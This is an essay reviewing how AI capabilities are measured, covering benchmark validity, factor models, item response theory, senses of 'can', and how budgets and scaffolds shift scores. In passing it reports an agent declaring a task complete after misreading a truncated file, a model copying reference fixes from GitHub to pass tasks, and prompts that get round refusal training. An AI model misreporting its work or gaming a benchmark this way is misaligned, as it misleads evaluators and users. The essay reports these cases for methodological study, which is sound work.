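There is already some evidence against it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort the benchmark scores of 591 language models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Psychologists also have less practice at this than the proposal might suggest. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, and that the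 validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Designers of AI benchmarks often don't say clearly what they are measuring. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers, then used a language model to remove those plainly off the subject, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

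Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability or other phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, the minimum needed to show convergent validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

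Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify using the benchmark to measure the ability. The second is difficult to follow. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for bad formatting even when its reasoning was right. Designers can avoid this by testing the formatting separately.

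Test questions can also be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, with which language models make more mistakes.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, as an example. Its designers clearly described the problems and how they differed from earlier sets, but did not analyse the errors. They also described the problems as useful for probing informal reasoning, although solving them takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but that it is a problem when people interpret the scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

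The review has weaknesses. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be among the most influential. The percentages also describe what papers reported, and a benchmark with no stated definition could still be a good measure, although nobody can check whether it is without a definition.

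### Putting validity in numbers

Cronbach and Meehl showed how correlations can set limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the trait it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in creativity test scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. The share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

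With more tests, researchers can use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. In its basic form,

x = Lf + e

where x lists a model's scores on the tests, f lists its hidden abilities (the factors), L records how strongly each test draws on each ability, and e is the error peculiar to each test. If two mathematics tests draw strongly on the same factor and a history test doesn't, that is convergent and discriminant evidence for a mathematical ability.

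Kearns thinks this method is misleading for language models because it ignores their size. Models with more weights tend to do better, and computer scientists describe this relationship with formulas called scaling laws. A newer kind, observational scaling laws, predicts performance on a new task from a few summary scores instead of from size. The technique used to calculate these scores treats all variation in existing benchmark results as meaningful, including any caused by error in the tests.

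Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences the hidden abilities, and the abilities produce the scores, with room for error at both stages:

x = L(w log n + u) + e

Here n is the number of weights in the model, w is the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%.

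The data come from 4,395 freely available models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles and language tasks. In a plain factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the question groups and was correlated with model size. In the structured statistical model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size.

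Kearns's own results don't support that conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. So the transformation split the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. The structured model's factors can also correlate with one another, so they could still share a general ability.

The structured model's results against other methods are also mixed. On the transformed scores, it did better than plain factor analysis on two standard measures that take simplicity into account as well as fit, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone. Kearns then hid each of the 19 groups of questions in turn and predicted the scores of the models that did best on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model and 1.473 for observational scaling laws, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637),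 and about 70% of it came from one group. The structured model is a reasonable way to include size in an estimate of ability, but Kearns hasn't shown that it predicts better.

### The same answers, different abilities

Any estimate of ability also depends on a theory of how ability produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, make this point using theories from educational testing. Most AI benchmarks implicitly use the simplest one, classical test theory, which treats the average score as the ability and anything else as random error.

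Item response theory takes account of which questions a model gets right. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(aθ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 throughout. A model that gets 73% of easy questions right (b = −1) has an ability of 0, while one that gets 73% of hard questions right (b = 1) has an ability of 2. Classical test theory would call them equal. Even two models that get the same number right on the same test can differ in ability, if one of them succeeds on questions with a higher a.

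Other theories divide ability into skills. Suppose a model gets a question that involves two skills wrong for lack of skill. The model lacks at least one of the skills if the question requires both, and it lacks both if either would be enough. What a tester concludes about the model from the same wrong answer therefore depends on what the tester assumed about the question.

Jo and Wilson used four theories to estimate the abilities of seven openly available models from their results on eight tasks, allowing for the effects of rewording. One model was equally accurate at finding words that belong to a category and at spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning. Models did badly at recommending films, which Jo and Wilson assumed requires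 social reasoning. One theory could account for the failures only through lower social reasoning scores. The other also included world knowledge as a skill. Under that theory, a lack of world knowledge explained much of the failure, and social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

The choice of theory mattered less for comparing models, because classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the seven models in the same order. A claim such as "this model is weak at social reasoning" is more fragile, because it depends on the researchers' own map of skills. A separate test of world knowledge would help show which map is better.

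Jo and Wilson also see a problem with applying any of these theories to language models unchanged. It is fairly reasonable to treat people's mistakes as random noise that averages out, but a language model's mistakes shift systematically with the wording, the settings and the earlier conversation. Asking more questions in the same style may therefore just repeat the same bias. They propose adding these effects to the theory and testing several wordings of each question. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody knows the range of wordings that users will choose.

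Some developers would say a benchmark only needs to help them improve their models or predict how a product will perform, and neither use requires a theory of reasoning. But people often use the same scores to make claims about general ability, and those claims depend on unstated assumptions.

### Scores that rise together

The main reply to these criticisms is that even if individual benchmarks are poor measures, a model that does well on one usually does well on others, so the scores must carry information about something general.

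The facts behind this reply are solid. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between groups of questions was 0.64. Kearns cites two earlier studies with similar results. Burnell and colleagues found an average of 0.56 across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 after removing redundant models, so near-copies of the same model are unlikely to explain the pattern. They named the main factor behind the correlations "Artificial General Ability".

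Model size explains some of the correlation between test scores. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of scores became slightly negatively correlated. Most of the correlation remained, but other factors, such as the amount and quality of training data, could also raise many scores at once.

A stronger test is whether old scores predict new ones, and here the results support the reply. In Kearns's experiment with hidden groups of questions, an AI model's scores on other questions predicted its results much better than its size did. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.561, about three times that of the structured model. The structured model and observational scaling laws both predicted better than size alone on all 19 groups.

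But the hidden questions came from the same collection and had the same multiple-choice format, so the shared ability may partly be skill at answering questions of that kind. The data are also old, from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, partly because its benchmarks did not test models' newer reasoning and agentic abilities. Among current models, the pattern can break down when the task changes, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-3.

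The reply also creates a problem for more specific claims. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with history questions as with other mathematics benchmarks, there is no evidence that it measures mathematical ability in particular. Kearns's data show some separation: two groups of questions about recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, while one about sport and one about working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. Researchers who cite the general pattern as evidence for a general ability still need differences like these to justify labels such as "mathematical reasoning".

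Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and performance on real work only helps a buyer choose between models. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% on the work a firm wants done. The correlation is 1, but the best model would still fail at 95% of the work.

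## What it means to say that a model can do something

A capability claim can fail even when the model has learned a general rule and the test measures it well, because the claim may be broader than the test results support. Suppose a company announces that its model can multiply six-digit numbers. In testing, the model got 98 of 100 products right, each time by sending the numbers to a calculator program. A school then installs the model on tablets without that program, and most of its answers are wrong.

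According to the concept account, this failure comes from the wording. "Can multiply" can mean narrowly that the model returns the right product when it has a calculator, or broadly that it works out the product itself. The company's evidence supports the narrow reading, but the school took the broad one, so the claim failed even though the model hadn't changed and would still pass the company's test.

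Almost any phrase has more than one reading, so that premise comes cheap. It matters only when the readings lead to different predictions, as they can with "understands". *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) reports how 15 models responded to 400 scenarios about human rights in people's lives. A grader marked each response from 1 to 5 on several scales, including comprehension of the situation and reasoning about what the situation permits. Every model did better on comprehension, by 0.81 points on average. With a pass mark of 4, seven models understand people's situations on the first scale and only one, GPT-6.1-sol, does on the second. (A 4 may be harder to get on one scale than on the other, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.)

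The premise about evidence needs checking case by case. If the model could also multiply without the calculator, the school would have been right, but it would have had no better evidence for its claim. So the argument shows only that the broad claim is unsupported, not that it is false.

The premise about the audience is the hardest to establish because it concerns what people believed. A critic who points to a vague announcement shows only that readers could have misunderstood it. The school, for example, may have known about the calculator and forgotten to install it. A company could find out what readers believe by asking them to predict how the model will do on a few specified tasks and comparing their predictions with the test results.

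### Five senses of "can"

"Can" may mean that a model has done something once, does it reliably, would do it if well prompted, could do it after more training, or does it in the way people do. The answers differ most in awkward cases:

| Sense of "can" | Multiplies only with a calculator | Succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | Refuses when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has done it once | Yes, with the calculator | Yes | Not so far |
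| Does it reliably | Only where there is a calculator | No | No |
| Would do it if well prompted | Not without the calculator | Perhaps, if the prompt was at fault | Often |
| Could do it after more training | Possibly | Possibly | Often, after very little |
| Does it as people do | Only as people with calculators do | Success rate doesn't show | Refusal doesn't show |

The calculator case depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the network itself and treat everything around it as background conditions. But they add that if testers hold a feature fixed in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. The company always supplies the calculator, so it can fairly say that its system multiplies, but the school has a different system.

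Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she isn't in a position to serve now. Describing the school's model this way would overstate its ability, because the player has the skill of serving herself, while the calculator does all the model's multiplying. The model only recognises that a question calls for multiplication and passes on the right numbers.

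The philosopher Anthony Kenny gives the example of a hopeless darts player, who may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Whether a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts resembles this player depends on how likely a lucky success is. If there are a thousand possible answers, guessing would produce one success in a thousand attempts. If the answer is a ten-page proof, random typing would practically never produce it, so one success is good evidence of some skill.

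A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may or may not be useful. If it is writing proofs and the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and a program that checks proofs can pick it out. A patient who asks for a diagnosis has no such program and, at the same success rate, will almost certainly get a wrong answer. The rate that matters also depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin point out that for something like hate speech, people may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model produces it.

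A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates capabilities from propensities, which are systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, and a refusal is evidence of a propensity. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that the training behind most refusals leaves the underlying ability intact. This training changes the network little compared with earlier training, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts get round it. So when a developer says that a model "can't" give instructions for a weapon, this may mean only that the model usually refuses.

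### "It would succeed if it tried"

An old theory, the conditional analysis of ability, allows that a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The theory holds that someone can do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI, proposing that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted their definition.

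A model is "trying" to do a task here if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This does not imply that the model has wishes or intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a test for it. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and gets 57. If the model is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt had also told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be right, but it wouldn't change with the numbers, so it wouldn't be an attempt at addition.

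To evaluate a model in this way, testers ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts, and look for a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. If only attempts can count as successes, then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A model that attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 380 right succeeds on 38% of the questions but in 95% of its attempts. Separating how often a model attempts a question from how often its attempts succeed also distinguishes the effects of different methods. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting worked examples in the prompt mainly makes an attempt more likely, asking for step-by-step working makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and training a model to refuse makes attempts rarer.

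Their account also explains why memorised answers don't show a general ability. An appraiser who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will get every one right, but only because he recognises the vases, so he couldn't judge a new one. Harding and Sharadin note that an auctioneer who sells only vases from that collection could still employ him. In the same way, a model may have an ability in one workplace that it lacks in general.

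The conditional analysis has well-known problems. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with such a horror of red sweets that he is unable to choose to take one. He would take one if he chose to, so the analysis implies that he can, but most people would say that he can't. The analysis also implies that a model whose training had made it refuse all harmful requests, however worded, would still be able to carry them out, which seems wrong.

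Harding and Sharadin can adopt a fix from other philosophers, under which someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves "practically available" unexplained, and that the phrase is itself about what someone is able to do. Harding and Sharadin have a better answer for language models than anyone has for people, because they can measure availability by the probability that the model will produce suitable text. But a language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so someone still has to decide how probable a text must be to count as available.

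Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, raises a problem about luck. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer who doesn't know which can block only one shaft against the rising water. To try to save all ten, the rescuer would have to guess. On the simple analysis, whether the rescuer can save them depends on whether that guess would be right. The problem is less serious for Harding and Sharadin, who require reliable success over many questions. A model that guesses between two answers would be right only about half the time, so it would not count as having the ability.

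More seriously, the test for attempts can lead testers to discard informative mistakes. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' study of school arithmetic, some models subtracted five kiwis because of an irrelevant remark in the problem. Such a remark shouldn't change the answer, so by the test these models weren't attempting the problem. Testers would discard both the right answer to the original and the wrong answer to the altered version, and the success rate on the remaining questions wouldn't reflect the weakness. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as testers discard more outputs, so a tester who uses their method should at least report how many were discarded.

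It isn't clear what some models are attempting. A base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, continues whatever text it receives, so a wrong answer may be a likely continuation. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues that this undermines studies that treat such answers as failed reasoning. Behavioural tests also can't distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same outputs, such as a real understanding of language and a perfect sensitivity to which words occur together. Harding and Sharadin accept this and suggest that researchers may have to examine what happens inside the network.

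### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A student can do well on an exam by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject and fail because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the two terms without mentioning knowledge, so that they fit machines. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

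Some critics complain that AI researchers readily suspect that a good score hides a lack of competence, but seldom suspect that a bad score hides competence. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's grammatical mistakes as slips but count a model's mistakes as proof of ignorance.

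The distinction is also easy to abuse. "Under ideal conditions" has no obvious limit, so someone determined to defend a model can blame every failure on the prompt, the format or a lack of time. If only successes count as evidence about competence, no result could show that the model lacks the ability.

A dispute about analogy puzzles shows how to test such a defence. Models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool. If counting is the obstacle, a model with a counting tool should do about as well on shuffled alphabets as on the ordinary one. If it still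 does badly, the defence fails, and any new one should be tested too.

Researchers can also look for competence outside a model's answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking at the probabilities a model gives to strings of words. A model may give the wrong answer when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, yet give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Others have looked inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition while its memorised answers still interfered with the results. In both cases the evidence of competence is independent of the failure, although a user still gets the wrong answer.

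Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if no person would use that method. Some critics say that a model lacks an ability unless it does the task as people do, a view Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". They agree with these critics that a model which looks up sums in an enormous table can't add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Their position seems right for most purposes, and it replaces the vague question of whether a model works like a person with the question of whether its method generalises, which researchers can test.

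### "Reasoning" and "AGI"

Larger words leave more room for misunderstanding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) sums up reasoning in a formula:

T, A = M(x, C)

One definition of reasoning is that a model, given a prompt and a context, produces intermediate text and an answer. By this definition a model reasons whenever it writes out its working, even if every step is wrong. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) collects more demanding definitions, such as thinking about something logically and systematically to make an inference. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) discusses the view that models perform no inference and that the appearance of reasoning is an illusion in the user.

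The claim that language models reason is trivially true if reasoning is defined loosely enough. If reasoning requires a mind and machines don't have one, the claim is false whatever the models do. Experiments can settle it only under definitions between these two, such as one that requires a model's conclusions to follow from its premises on unfamiliar problems. People can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether models "really" reason, because they define reasoning differently.

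"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is a worse term, because companies and researchers also use it as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus". OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft counts AGI as achieved only when the company has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight meanings of "general", including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, handling many kinds of data, and doing well on data outside the training set.

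They describe five further problems with AGI as a goal. Vague aims lead to experiments that can't refute anything. Engineers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The goal also hides choices about values, is popular largely because of money and fashion, and excludes people and disciplines that should have a say. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead.

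Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They discuss a proposal for levels of AGI, modelled on the levels of driving automation, and admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids their objections. But they think the term's cultural associations would continue to encourage hype, and that a single grand goal would still crowd out specific ones. Their argument is strong as a case for specific claims but weaker as a case against grand goals. They say that if the field must have a grand goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, but people disagree about what that means at least as much as they do about AGI.

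### One intelligence or many

Some disagreements about AGI are about what intelligence is, not just how to define terms. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to particular surroundings, and that no common scale can rank them.

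Legg and Hutter's formula for the intelligence of a system π is a clear statement of realism:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is how well the system does in environment μ, and w(μ) is the weight given to that environment. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems, just as changing the mix of tasks can. A realist therefore needs a good reason for choosing one set of weights over another, and pluralists doubt that such a reason exists. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked, which works very well in an empty desert but would work badly in a forest.

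Pluralism also has a drawback. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Realists and pluralists draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When larger models improve at many tasks together, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see systems getting better at tests that people chose. When a model fails, realists expect engineers to fix the problem, while pluralists suspect a difference in kind. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) offers evidence that either side could use. It estimated several AI systems' abilities on eight dimensions and found profiles of broadly the same shape at different overall levels. Language and memory for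 facts were among the strongest dimensions, and planning and object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) were among the weakest. Realists could argue that the different levels look like amounts of one thing. Pluralists could reply that the common shape might only reflect similar training, and that a single number would leave out the persistent weak spots.

More data of this sort won't settle what intelligence is, but researchers can test whether a model's abilities depend on a common capacity. If developers improve a model's planning and its object permanence improves without any training on it, that is evidence of a common capacity. If each weakness needs its own remedy, the pluralist view is better for predicting what a model will do next, whether or not it is right about intelligence.

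### When a benchmark defines the ability

A benchmark can settle what the name of an ability means without anyone arguing for that meaning. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that every benchmark rests on a theory of the ability it tests, because its designers have to decide what counts as evidence of that ability. Developers then build systems that do well on the benchmark, and researchers come to think of the ability as whatever those systems have. The familiar complaint that a measure stops working once people aim at it assumes that the definition of the ability stays fixed, whereas Kalaitzidis thinks that the definition itself changes. Equating reasoning with written working may be an example.

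Kalaitzidis proposes an audit in which researchers state the claimed ability, identify the theory behind it, work out what a system would need according to that theory, and check whether the benchmark could distinguish such a system from one that gets the same results in a simpler way. The worked example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously, as animals do. One of their tests compares how many trials a system and a human need to learn a new task. Their proposal draws on cybernetics, which treats learning as correcting errors through continuous feedback from the surroundings. A system that made no use of such feedback could still need few trials if its earlier training covered similar tasks. Kalaitzidis would therefore interrupt the feedback and see whether the learning suffers.

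That is a good experiment, and the audit would have caught the company with the calculator. But Kalaitzidis has applied the audit to only one proposal, and presents the resulting tests as untested candidates. The standard is also very strict, because a benchmark fails if a system without the intended mechanism could pass it. A machine that learned as quickly and as widely as a person, but by some other means, would count as a false positive. Millière and Rathkopf would ask why the means matter if the method is general. Kalaitzidis's best answer is that the mechanism should predict how a system behaves in new conditions. *The Evaluation Trap* says that the framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict this just as well, but nobody has made that comparison yet.

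### Precise claims that also fail

The main objection to the concept account is that claims with no ambiguous words fail too. For example, a prediction that Nishat and colleagues' small model would do as well on large grids as on small ones would have been wrong, whatever "reasoning" means.

*Semantic Deception* (2025) gives another case. Its researchers gave models simple additions in which the meanings of the symbols were misleading, and the models struggled. Everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. (The researchers went on to conclude that talk of "reasoning" in language models is misleading and potentially dangerous, which is a very broad conclusion to draw from a test of addition.)

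Defenders of the concept account could reply that "can add" was ambiguous, because nobody had said which symbols the claim covered. Sometimes that's fair, but if they blame every failure on ambiguity, their account can explain any failure afterwards but can't predict one. Blaming every wrong answer on performance has the same fault. The remedy is to state the claim's range before the test, for example "adds any two three-digit numbers, in any ten symbols that the prompt defines", so that a failure within that range shows the claim is false.

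Clearer wording would have helped the school, which needed to know about the calculator. But clearer wording would not have shown what Nishat and colleagues' model would do on a larger grid.

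## Test settings that understate or overstate ability

The school changed the system but not the model when it installed the model without a calculator. Testers also change the system when they choose a prompt, tools, a scaffold, a thinking time, a budget and a number of attempts. A score measures the model together with all of these choices, which is why *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends evaluating the "deployed configuration" instead of the base model. The score understates what the model will do in use if the model has less to work with in the test, and overstates it if the model has more.

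Researchers can measure the effect of one setting by changing it and keeping the others fixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model thinks, on 161 tasks for AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% on the lowest budget and 55.9% on the highest, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 57.8% and 61.5% and did best on the middle budget. GPT-5.4's lead therefore shrank from 25.5 points on the lowest budget to 4.3 on the highest.

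Even minor test settings can matter. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of published studies that often used outdated models, notes that the temperature (how random a model's word choice is) and the cap on output length can change the ranking of the best models.

### Larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models in one scaffold with much larger budgets than usual. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They counted the budget in tokens and let a model submit up to 999 answers per run. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

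| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain from raising the limit | Gain from further submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
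| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. The gains from a higher limit also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The token budget can still matter on SWE-Bench Pro despite the tiny gain there, since 16 million tokens is already a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%, but that models had stopped improving much on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

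A cap on tokens lowers the measured time horizon. On cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The best models had an 80% chance of success on cybersecurity tasks of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated growth trend in the time horizon over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

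Running out of tokens explains only some failures, though. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to produce cheap solutions to large jobs, and removing this limit helped some of them substantially. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent had stopped on its own. One agent read a file that its tool had truncated, ignored the warning, and concluded that a job with millions of items had only 49. It declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped.

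### Different scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold (or harness) often matters more than which leading model runs in it. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points (from 45.9% to 55.4%) in Anthropic's own scaffold. Giving an agent fewer tools can also help, as in a case from the company Vercel, where cutting them from 15 to two raised the agent's success rate from 80% to 100%.

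These examples come from groups with different aims, and people are more likely to report large effects than small ones. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published hypotheses in advance, then ran a controlled comparison of five models on general-assistant tasks in three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

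That 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, so the gap doesn't only reflect how the scaffold organised the work. The other two scaffolds had the same tools as each other, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% in one and 86.0% in the other. On the harder tasks, with the spoiled runs excluded, Opus depended on its scaffold about as much as the much weaker Haiku 4.5 did, although Starace had expected the most capable models to depend on it least.

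In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found smaller scaffold effects on a repaired version of that benchmark. They ran three models in three scaffolds each. GLM-5.3's scores varied by only 0.9 points across scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but both solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The weaker Inkling varied by 7.5 points, and on a set of 51 hard tasks it solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another. Overall, the choice of model explained about nine times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' claim, though they could reply that it concerns models of similar ability and that Inkling is clearly behind the other two.

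How much model rankings change between scaffolds depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings of the same models under different scaffolds, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second score is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.58.

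Small tests can make a scaffold look more important than it is. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, a difference of only four tasks out of 15. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings moved its score by 13 points.

A scaffold can also raise a score by letting the model find the answers. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, one frontier model had copied the reference fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 accounted for about 16 points on the original benchmark of 731 tasks. Programmers look things up too, but they can't copy the fix for a new bug because it isn't on the internet yet.

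### Success in at least one attempt

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these settings. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is about 0.89. The probability that every attempt succeeds is pᵏ, which for the same model is 0.008 with three attempts. *Claw-Eval* counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all three attempts.

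The share of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts is a useful figure for proofs, because a program can check the attempts and pick out a correct one. It is also the right figure for many dangers. A hacker, for example, can keep trying to break into a system, will know when an attempt has worked, and needs only one success. The figure is not useful for diagnosing a patient, where a program can't pick out the correct answer. It also misleads when failed attempts do harm. For example, a firm can't send a customer ten different replies and hope that one is correct.

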